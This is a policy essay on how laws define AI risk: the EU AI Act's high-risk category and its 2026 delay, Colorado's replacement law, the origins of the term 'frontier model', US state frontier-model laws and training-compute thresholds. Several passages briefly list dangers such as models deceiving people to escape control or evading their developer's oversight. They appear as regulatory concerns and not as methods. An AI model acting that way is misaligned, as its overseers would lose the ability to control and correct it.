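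OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before EU governments agreed on their negotiating position. Their text added rules for general-purpose AI, which the 2021 proposal had lacked. It applied many of the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that might be put to a high-risk use, unless the provider had excluded all such uses in good faith. The text left the details to a later act.

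ChatGPT made it hard to postpone deciding which uses should count when classifying an AI system as high-risk. People used the same product to write essays, computer code and job advertisements, and OpenAI had not chosen any of these uses. Nearly all chatbots would be high-risk if every possible use counted. But if only declared uses counted, a small firm that built a hiring tool on OpenAI's model would have to answer for training data it had never seen.

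The negotiators put the duties of developers of general-purpose models in a separate chapter, which let them leave the intended-use test for systems in place. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026, says that the Act regulates systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

### A hiring tool and a chatbot that can hack

The tool that ranks job applicants is an AI system but not part of a regulated product, so the first route doesn't apply. However, Annex III lists systems intended for recruitment, including those that filter applications. The exemption doesn't cover the tool, because it profiles people by evaluating their likely performance at work.

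The tool is high-risk even if a recruiter can overrule it. The European Commission gives the example of a ranking system whose users keep full discretion, which it still classifies as high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so a company can't use it to avoid that classification. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* concludes that the exemption offers employers limited relief. A program that only booked the interviews would probably not be classified as high-risk.

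A general chatbot's ability to find flaws in software and write programs to exploit them has no effect on whether it is high-risk. No entry in Annex III mentions cyberattacks. The entry on critical infrastructure covers AI that helps keep a power grid safe, but not AI that could help someone attack it. If a criminal uses the chatbot to break into a hospital's network, that counts as misuse and does not change the chatbot's classification.

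The chatbot may still be high-risk for a separate reason. Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines treats a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed systems, one that may be hard to rebut. Paragraph 12 resembles the rule that governments proposed in 2022 and the final Act left out.

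So the chatbot could count as high-risk because it can rank job applicants. Its provider could then remove it from the category by clearly excluding hiring, credit scoring and the other listed uses in all its materials, even though this would not reduce the chatbot's hacking ability. The rules for general-purpose models might still require its developer to deal with that ability, but the high-risk rules would not.

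### Attempts to measure the category

The Commission estimated in 2021 that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. *AI Act* (2023), by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in business, tested this estimate on 106 systems for ordinary company functions such as marketing and accounting. It classified 18% as high-risk, 42% as low-risk and one system as possibly prohibited. The remaining 40% were unclear, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been from 18% to 58%.

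Nine of the ten systems for human resources were high-risk, while thirteen of the fourteen for marketing and sales were low-risk. Many of the unclear cases depended on a single undefined word. Annex III covered software that allocates tasks to workers, for example, but appliedAI could not tell what counted as a "task" or how allocating one differed from recommending it. It was also unsure whether an AI component was a "safety component" if a backup would prevent harm when the component failed.

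These figures are now mainly of historical interest. appliedAI worked from drafts of the law, and the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* warns that the 2023 classifications were made without considering the Article 6(3) exemption. The database had grown to 641 systems by September 2024.

*Risky Business or Safe Bets*, a newer and larger study by the appliedAI Institute, covers 628 German AI startups and 2,451 uses of their products. A language model classified each use from public descriptions, and lawyers reviewed the results. The institute could not classify 69 startups. Of the other 559, it rated 25.4% as high-risk, 26.3% as having only transparency duties and 48.3% as low-risk. It concluded that the Commission's estimate does not apply to German startups.

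That conclusion is too strong, because the two figures count different things. The Commission estimated the share of applications, while the institute labelled each startup by its riskiest use, and the average startup had about four. If each use had an independent 7% chance of being high-risk, the chance that a startup with four uses had at least one would be

1 − 0.93⁴ ≈ 25%

A startup's products usually resemble one another, so the real share of high-risk uses is probably above 7%, though it could still be within the Commission's 5–15% range. The study shows that more young companies may face these duties than that estimate suggests, and the cost can be large for them. A 2021 study that the institute cites put the first-year cost for one product at €216,000 to €319,000 for a firm with 50 employees.

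Companies also find the classification difficult. *Self-Service or Not* (2026), a study of practitioners who tried to apply the rules, describes the work as "far from straightforward". Part of the uncertainty in these counts therefore comes from the definition, and better data would not remove it.

### Copies and near-copies abroad

Lawmakers elsewhere copied whole phrases from the OECD's definition of an AI system, but they mostly copied the method behind the EU's "high-risk" category, which is to name sensitive uses and attach duties to them.

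| Law or bill | Term | What resembles EU law | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's bill, 2022 | "high-impact" | Heavier duties for some systems | Left the criteria to later regulations |
| Brazil's bill, 2023 | "high-risk" | A list of uses, and some bans | More rights for the people affected |
| Colorado's law, 2024 | "high-risk" | A list of important decisions | AI must be a substantial factor in the decision; no product route |
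| South Korea's law, 2024 | "high-impact" | A list of sensitive areas | The system must also have a significant effect; no bans |
| Vietnam's law, 2025 | "high-risk" | Duties that rise with risk | Three levels; also counts harm to national security |

Because Canada's bill left a definition blank, companies and campaigners could not tell what it would regulate. In late 2023 the minister proposed seven classes of use. Most, including employment and biometrics, were close to the EU's list, but he added the moderation and ranking of online content. The bill died in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament.

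An earlier draft of Brazil's AI bill treated the algorithms that recommend social media posts as high-risk. Senators removed that provision before the Senate passed the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

South Korea's law took effect in January 2026. It requires both a listed area and a significant effect on life, safety or basic rights, so it is closer to the two-part test of the 2020 White Paper than to the EU's final Act. A company that is unsure of its status can ask the science ministry to decide. This avoids some of the guesswork that appliedAI found. Fines are at most 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is much lower than in Europe.

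In the United States, Virginia's legislature passed a bill on "high-risk" AI in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. A Texas legislator proposed similar duties, but the law Texas adopted that year omits them and mainly prohibits certain intentional abuses.

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention requires governments to adopt measures that are "graduated and differentiated" according to the severity and likelihood of harm, but it sets no tiers. Each government decides how to do this and whether any uses need a ban. A fixed list would have been hard to agree on because the negotiators included the United States, Canada and Japan, none of which had such a law. The EU had reason to accept the looser text because its own Act could implement the convention. Tiers also fit a human rights treaty poorly, because a government has to protect people's rights even when the system violating them is not on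 the list.

### What changed in 2026

The high-risk duties in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. It cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. The legislators finished work on the regulation in July, a few weeks before the original deadline.

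The delay also permanently exempts some systems. The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the start date only if its design later changes significantly. A hiring tool first sold to private employers in November 2027 may therefore never have to comply, as long as its design does not change significantly. Under the old date, it would have had to comply from its first day on sale. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

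The omnibus left the Annex III list unchanged but narrowed the product route. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger somebody. For example, software that saves electricity in a lift normally wouldn't count, but it would if a fault could make the lift drop.

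Industrial machinery, including many robots, moved from the AI Act's direct requirements to the EU's machinery law. The Commission has to write equivalent requirements under that law by August 2028, so the protection depends on the Commission meeting that deadline. The Commission can also exempt other products from particular AI Act duties if the safety laws covering them protect people at least as well. Smaller companies get simpler paperwork.

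Providers that use the Article 6(3) exemption still have to register their systems, though with fewer details. The Commission had wanted to abolish this registration. Keeping it matters because the provider alone decides whether the exemption applies, and without a public entry outsiders might never learn of its decision.

The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presents the omnibus as simplification that preserves the law's risk-based approach. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, agrees that the omnibus changed little of substance but considers this a failure. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only gave Brussels more time. She underrates the exemption for systems sold before the new date, which will matter a good deal to companies with products already on sale. But the high-risk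 category kept most of its contents, and its main duties do not yet apply to anyone.

Colorado did nearly the reverse. Its 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent high-risk AI from discriminating against people, to manage risks, and to carry out impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed it while asking for changes, and legislators later postponed it to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued to stop it, and a federal court froze enforcement. According to LawFuel, the House passed a replacement by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1, and Polis signed it on 14 May 2026.

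Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes a new law that drops the term "high-risk" and regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision, for instance about a the job, a loan or medical care. The law also drops the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people that they use the technology, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days, let people correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, offer review by a person who may not simply defer to the technology.

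Colorado's law covers the hiring tool, as Europe's does, because it lists ranking applicants as an example of material influence. In Colorado, the developer of a general-purpose AI product is generally not responsible if a customer uses it for hiring without the developer's knowledge, but under the European Commission's draft guidelines, advertising such a product as suitable for everything could be enough to make its provider responsible.

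Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the EU's delay and the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws among the signs of the worries about overregulation that led to the repeal. The EU's institutions reached their provisional deal only on 7 May, a week before Polis signed, so the deal can hardly have started Colorado's revision. But the Commission had proposed a delay the previous November, which opponents of the Colorado law could cite. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI persuades the court to block it.

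### The case for judging by use, and the case against

The same language model can suggest a film or help to decide who gets welfare benefits, and only the second use can leave someone without money for food. A law based only on capability would treat the two uses alike. It could also miss simple software that does serious harm, as Robodebt's did. Judging by use also makes enforcement easier, because an official can read a product's instructions and advertising without running experiments on it. The list, like the chemical weapons treaty's definition by purpose, also continues to apply when technology changes.

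These advantages depend on the provider choosing a use and describing it honestly. Providers have a reason to describe their products narrowly, which paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines is meant to prevent. AI agents make the problem harder because users may decide what an agent is for only after buying it, and may change its task every hour. Under the Act, a business that repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use becomes responsible as a provider. This covers an employer who uses a general agent to screen job applicants, but not a criminal who uses one to attack a network, because attacking networks is not on the list of high-risk uses.

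Adding "cyberattacks" to Annex III would achieve little, because no provider would declare such a purpose. Legislators would have to consider what a system can do, as they did in the omnibus. It bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers systems built for this purpose. It also covers a system whose "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider has not installed reasonable safeguards.

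Under a similar rule for cyberattacks, the provider of the general chatbot would need working safeguards however it marketed the chatbot. This rule would be harder to write than the one on images. A court can recognise a forbidden image, but the same explanation of a software flaw may help a hospital repair its network or a criminal break into it. Legislators would have to decide how much help to allow, and regulators would have to test whether chatbots exceed that limit.

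## "Frontier model" in summits and laws

A "frontier model" is, roughly, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Rules for frontier models apply however people use the model, unlike the EU's high-risk category, which depends on use. Researchers first defined the term for such rules in May 2023. That November, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on risks at the frontier of AI, and in September 2025 California made "frontier model" a legal term.

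### Who used the word first

Jack Stilgoe, a British scholar of science policy, wrote in October 2023 that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI". *Frontier AI* (2023), a Making Science Public blog post on the phrase's history, found earlier uses. In March 2018 China Daily reported that China's science minister wanted experts who could tackle "frontier AI-related science issues". The earliest academic articles the post found, from 2019, also had Chinese authors and dealt with medicine and finance. In these earlier texts, "frontier" meant advanced.

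In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing AI models for dangerous abilities and gave the word "frontier" a loose definition. A frontier model had to be close to or above the average capability of the best existing models. It also had to differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities, because researchers understand new kinds of model less well.

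Two months later, in July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues defined frontier AI by its danger in their paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. Some of them later wrote in Lawfare that they had "introduced the term", but the term was already in use and only this meaning was new. Stilgoe was wrong about the term but had a point about the definition, because four of the paper's 24 authors gave OpenAI as an affiliation and OpenAI published the paper on its own website.

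### Four definitions from 2023

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, on 26 July 2023. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* announcement gives a definition of "frontier model" that was also a condition of membership. The British government wrote another definition for the AI Safety Summit it held at Bletchley Park that November, and explained it in *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The governments at the summit then signed the Bletchley Declaration, which contains its own definition.

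| Text | Key wording | What decides | Narrow systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, July | "highly capable foundation models" that "could possess dangerous capabilities" | Danger | Excluded |
| Frontier Model Forum, July | "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" | Being better than the best | Excluded |
| British summit paper, October | "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" | Being at least as good as the best | Not "frontier AI", but on the agenda if dangerous |
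| Bletchley Declaration, November | The British test, plus "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm | Capability, with danger added for narrow systems | Included |

Anderljung and colleagues had severe dangers in mind, such as a model that helps a non-expert make a biological weapon or that deceives people to escape their control. They wrote "could" because most of the precautions they proposed have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. But a regulator would then have to estimate how dangerous a model was before deciding whether the rules covered it. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a law, and some of them would have preferred one based on whether a model exceeds existing capabilities.

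Read strictly, the companies' definition excluded every model that existed in July 2023, because none was more capable than the best existing model. The British wording avoids this problem with "match or exceed".

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a definition based on danger departs from the ordinary meaning of "frontier", because it would eventually cover models far behind the state of the art. Covering them is still sensible for safety, since a model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after a better model appears.

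Anderljung and colleagues treated narrow systems less consistently. As evidence that dangerous abilities were already emerging, they cited a drug-discovery program that researchers had used to look for poisons, which generated more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons. Yet their definition excludes such a program because it does only one kind of task. They argued that whoever builds a dangerous narrow tool usually intends or foresees the harm, so a law written specifically for such tools would be more suitable.

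British officials also hesitated over whether to include narrow AI systems. Their summit paper covered some dangerous ones, but the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the same summit, left out AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The Bletchley Declaration included narrow systems, but the sentence that mentions them ends with the condition that models match or exceed the most advanced ones, which may apply to narrow systems as well.

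### Shared authors and shared wording

The British government set up a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. On 7 September it renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. UKTN (2023) quotes the official definition of frontier AI as "highly capable foundation models, which could have dangerous capabilities" sufficient to threaten public safety and global security. The full definition is word for word the same as one in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July summary by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation.

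By October the government's wording had moved closer to the companies'. Its summit definition, like the Forum's, requires a model to "perform a wide variety of tasks" and compares its capabilities with those "present in" the most advanced models. The summit paper acknowledges building on definitions from "various civil society and corporate actors".

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 also seems to have borrowed wording from the July paper. One of the paper's examples of a dangerous capability is evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation". The order refers to evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation", as quoted in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. The order used a different name, "dual-use foundation model", for the models it covered.

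Many of the same people were involved at several stages. Seven people co-wrote both the May and July papers. Eight of the July paper's 24 authors listed an AI company among their affiliations, and a ninth had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. Three of the Forum's four founding companies had ties to the July paper through these authors, and the fourth, Anthropic, had a co-author on the May paper.

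The papers also had links to the British government. Anderljung spent much of 2022 on secondment to the Cabinet Office, advising on AI regulation, according to 80,000 Hours. techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce* reports that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-wrote the May paper, joined the taskforce's advisory board. He also reviewed the discussion paper, as did Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the May paper, and Sara Hooker, who co-wrote the July one. Jade Leung, who co-wrote both the May and July papers, left OpenAI to work for the taskforce that autumn.

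The matching text leaves little doubt that British officials took their September definition from GovAI. The personal connections help explain how they came across it, but they don't show that companies dictated the policy. The July paper recommended that developers register and submit to outside scrutiny, and it discussed requiring licences, but Britain adopted the vocabulary without the licences. The paper also warned that rules that rely on industry expertise may come to favour industry. The reviewers of the discussion paper included Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI.

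The summit's agenda is a clearer sign of influence, because it concentrated on misuse and loss of control, two of the main concerns of both papers. It is less clear why the government replaced danger with relative capability as its test in October. It may have done so to spare companies from conceding that their products are dangerous, or because a capability test was easier for the United States and China to agree to.

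### From Seoul to three American states

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The commitments used the British definition but extended it to "models or systems", so a model could qualify because of the tools attached to it. Each company promised to publish a framework setting out the level at which it would consider severe risks intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

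Publishing a framework was easier than writing a good one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's risk-modelling method at 9%, partly because the company had chosen which categories of danger to track before working out how harm might occur.

Later summits paid less attention to these dangers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a shift from safety to sovereignty, investment and adoption. Developers still used the word "frontier" in New Delhi in February 2026, but for new commitments about sharing statistics on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. These commitments have little to do with the severe threats to public safety in the July 2023 definition.

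American states turned the Seoul promise into a legal duty. California's governor vetoed the state's first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, regardless of whether it is dangerous or among the best.

Danger comes in through a separate term, "catastrophic risk", which determines what developers have to assess. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) sets out the version in New York's law. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in one of three ways:

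- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

All three resemble dangers that Anderljung and colleagues listed in 2023.

Both states also define a "large frontier developer" as one with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework. Smaller developers of frontier models only have to publish information about each model and report serious incidents. SB 53 requires less than SB 1047 did. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the law requires no annual outside audits, allows 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident, and caps fines at $1 million per violation.

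New York's legislature had acted first, passing the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025 (Gluck, 2025, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, the two states' definitions originally differed, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on condition that it be amended. SB 53 was already law by then, and the Carnegie Endowment found that the amended Act copies much of its text, including its definitions of foundation model, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident.

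Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Dunne (2026) describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set with shared scope and definitions, to which Illinois added independent third-party audits. Copying the definitions was attractive because it let Illinois increase companies' duties without making them work out again which of their models the law covered.

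By October 2026 these were the three states that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed as having enacted such laws. Most of the duties have yet to begin:

- California's law has applied since January 2026.
- New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced an enforcement team a week later.
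- Illinois's law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).
- The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.
- Biden's executive order is no longer in force, because President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and sees an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks even though the federal government has opposed state laws. New York's proposed "RAISE Act 2.0" would go further. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that it would require audits by state-licensed auditors, give regulators more power to examine how companies develop models, and potentially limit the computing resources those companies may use.

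### "Foundation model" and the European alternative

Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021 for a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The definition does not require the model to be especially capable, so a small, free language model counts.

The European Parliament's June 2023 draft of the AI Act used the term "foundation model" for models "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". EU negotiators later dropped this wording and adopted the term "general-purpose AI model". California's SB 53 uses both of the Parliament's phrases in its definition of frontier models.

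The EU had practical reasons to use a different term. EU governments had already drafted rules for "general purpose AI" in 2022, before Anderljung and colleagues published anything about frontier AI. The researchers avoided "general-purpose AI" so that nobody would confuse their narrower category with the EU's. The EU also wanted some duties, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy, to apply to general-purpose models well below the frontier, so it needed a broad term for all general-purpose models and a second term for the most capable.

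The second term is "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". EU officials knew "systemic risk" from banking rules and a 2022 law on online platforms, where it refers to harm that spreads widely because many people depend on the same firm. The AI Act's definition includes damage to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and the European Commission may consider how many users a model has. A popular chatbot that discriminated against people on a large scale could pose a systemic risk in Europe but would not pose a catastrophic risk in New York, where the law defines such risk by deaths, serious injuries and property damage.

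Even so, the EU kept much of the idea of a frontier. A model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This is almost the British wording from October 2023, and negotiators settled the European text in the following months. They may have borrowed the British wording, or they and the British may both have adapted the companies' definition. According to *Legal Considerations*, the EU's category is probably much broader than the American executive order's, because the Act presumes these capabilities at a lower threshold of computing power and lets the Commission designate models below that threshold.

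The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio, also avoids "frontier" as its main term, although governments commissioned it at Bletchley. It uses "general-purpose AI", meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. This term suits a report that covers privacy, bias and jobs as well as weapons and loss of control. It also means the experts don't have to redefine their subject whenever a company releases a better model.

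### Three difficult models

Three kinds of model that could do serious harm count as frontier models under some definitions but not others. The first is a biological design tool that can redesign viruses but cannot hold a conversation. The second is a small distilled model, trained on a larger model's answers, that can hack almost as well as the larger model but is much worse at most other tasks. The third is a general model that outperforms every product on sale but is used only inside the company that developed it.

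| Definition | Biological design tool | Small distilled model | Unreleased internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | No | Yes, if its hacking is dangerous enough | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | No | No | Yes |
| British summit paper, 2023 | Not "frontier AI", but within the summit's scope | No | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
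| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No | No | Yes |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, if training used enough computing power |
| EU systemic-risk tier, 2024 | No | Only if the Commission designates it | Generally not before release |

Most of the definitions exclude the design tool because they require a general-purpose model. Biden's executive order dealt with such tools better by setting a separate, much lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The state laws' shared terms don't cover these tools, since SB 53 requires a model designed for general output.

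The distilled model shows that a model can be dangerous without being the best. SB 53 probably doesn't cover it because its own training used little computing power, even though its abilities come from a model whose training used a great deal. California legislators had considered a partial remedy. *Legal Considerations* describes a May 2024 draft of SB 1047 that also covered models expected to perform as well as one trained above the threshold in 2024, but legislators later removed this test. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 expressly covered some distilled models, but Bot Mutiny's description of frontier models under the final law mentions only the computing power used to train them.

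Most of the definitions cover unreleased models, but people outside the company can apply them only if they know the model exists. California's law requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from using its models internally. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company may face European duties earlier if it uses the model to run a service for customers, but a model that only helps its own researchers could stay outside the rules for months. That would matter if the model were stolen or escaped the researchers' control.

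### Objections to the word

*The harms of terminology* (Helfrich, 2024) argues that people should reject the term "frontier AI" altogether, because the metaphor has a colonial history and directs attention towards speculative dangers and away from people whom AI already harms. *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024) likewise argues that talk of frontiers has given Americans a "permission structure" for imperialism and exploitation.

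The word "frontier" flatters AI companies by making them sound like explorers. The Frontier Model Forum also made it a mark of status by admitting only organisations that develop and deploy frontier models. There is less evidence that the metaphor has led to gentler treatment of these companies. In California it has had nearly the opposite effect, because a company that trains a frontier model takes on duties that other AI companies don't have.

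The complaint about attention is more convincing when applied to Bletchley. The British government deliberately left misinformation, bias and job losses to other international bodies. Stilgoe said the government had let the industry set the agenda and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". The roboticist Noel Sharkey wanted regulators to deal instead with inaccurate and prejudiced systems in policing and job interviews.

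The government had a fair answer, because the Council of Europe was already writing a treaty on AI and human rights and the EU was regulating uses such as hiring. But a meeting of world leaders attracts more attention than a drafting committee. *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, by the philosopher Seth Lazar, defends looking ahead as long as people stay within what they can reasonably infer from present knowledge. The risks also look less speculative than they did in 2023. CSIS notes that recent advances in models' capabilities have renewed attention to them, even as the summits have moved on to other topics.

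A plainer term would avoid Helfrich's objection to the metaphor, but it might still have the problem of a moving frontier. Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* now defines a frontier model as one that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least twelve months. Suppose a company releases model A in January and a rival releases a better model, B, in June. A remains a frontier model until the following June, when B has been in wide use for a year. A then drops out of the category, although its capabilities have not changed. If A's developer has let people download it, thousands of copies may still be in use.

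*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* warns that such a definition could leave a regulatory gap for models behind the frontier, and notes that some researchers prefer "highly capable foundation models" for this reason. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, an online post that compares the alternatives, finds "frontier AI" useful for the best current models but raises the same concern about the models behind them. The Forum can use a moving definition because the definition determines only who may join. It chose the later wording partly to let in more members.

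SB 53 avoids this problem because a model that crosses its fixed threshold stays in the category, but the definition can still become outdated in other ways. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) explains that California relies on recommendations to its legislature to update definitions, while New York lets regulators make rules directly.

Supporters of the frontier category reply that it limits heavy duties to the few firms able to meet them. Anderljung and colleagues wanted clear exemptions so that academics and small developers would not have to prove their models harmless. The state laws provide these exemptions through thresholds for computing power and revenue. A university laboratory that adapts a small language model can be sure it has no duties under SB 53, whereas a start-up with a hiring tool may face the full high-risk requirements in Europe.

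This is a good reason to have a frontier category, but it depends on the assumption that dangerous models are also expensive. A small biology company could fail to meet the revenue test, and its powerful design tool could fall outside the definition of a frontier model. Governments would then need other rules, such as requiring firms that make DNA to check what their customers order.

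## Training-compute thresholds

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵. Both thresholds measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, rather than what the model can do. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication.

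People often mistake this total for a speed. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* gave the US threshold as 100 septillion (10²⁶) calculations per second, but a computer that fast would reach the threshold in one second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, running at its full speed of 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that speed, ten thousand of these chips would need about a year to perform 10²⁶ operations.

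### The estimate and two examples

The developer of a language model can estimate its training compute before training starts:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values), and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It then performs about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the model.

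A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, about the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, needs

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, like the largest Llama 3.1, needs

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

The larger model exceeds the EU's threshold but not the American one, and the smaller model exceeds neither. Meta could have pushed the smaller model over the EU's threshold by training it on about 24 trillion tokens, without adding any parameters.

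Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, so N counts only the parameters in use. V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly half as much as the 70-billion-parameter model took.

### Where 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ came from

In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues offered 10²⁶ FLOP as an example of a simple threshold for frontier AI. President Biden's executive order used the same number that October. It required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The order did not explain either number. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called the main threshold arbitrary and a short-term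 measure.

The order was probably aimed at the next generation of models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, the leading model of the time, with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifth of the American threshold. In 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener defended a similarly high threshold in California's SB 1047, which also used 10²⁶. In a letter quoted by ABC News, he wrote that the threshold excluded many models that "lack the ability to cause critical harm", as tests of released models had shown. His argument explains why a legislator might set the threshold above GPT-4, but not why it should be 10²⁶ rather than half or twice that.

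EU negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ in December 2023, less than six weeks after Biden's order. TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time* reports that the Commission called the number an initial threshold, chosen to capture the current generation of frontier models. The Commission also said legislators had not considered whether it would apply to particular models such as GPT-4, which is hard to reconcile with that aim. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply*, which covers the same briefing, complains that nobody could tell which companies the stricter rules were for.

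On 9 December, the law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) called the EU's line too high because he thought only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and one or two other models passed it. By contrast, Jack Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that the EU's 10²⁵ line would catch more companies than the EU expected. The tenfold gap between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ was also smaller than it looks, because the compute used for notable models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest models would cover the gap in about twenty months.

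### A number that outlived its order

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but the 10²⁶ threshold was already in use elsewhere. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* notes that the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules from the last days of the Biden administration, used it to identify "controlled models". The Trump administration abandoned those rules in May.

That September, SB 53 defined a frontier model by "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations", wording identical to the order's. New York and Illinois use the same threshold. The shared definition omits the order's lower threshold for biological models.

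### The case for counting operations

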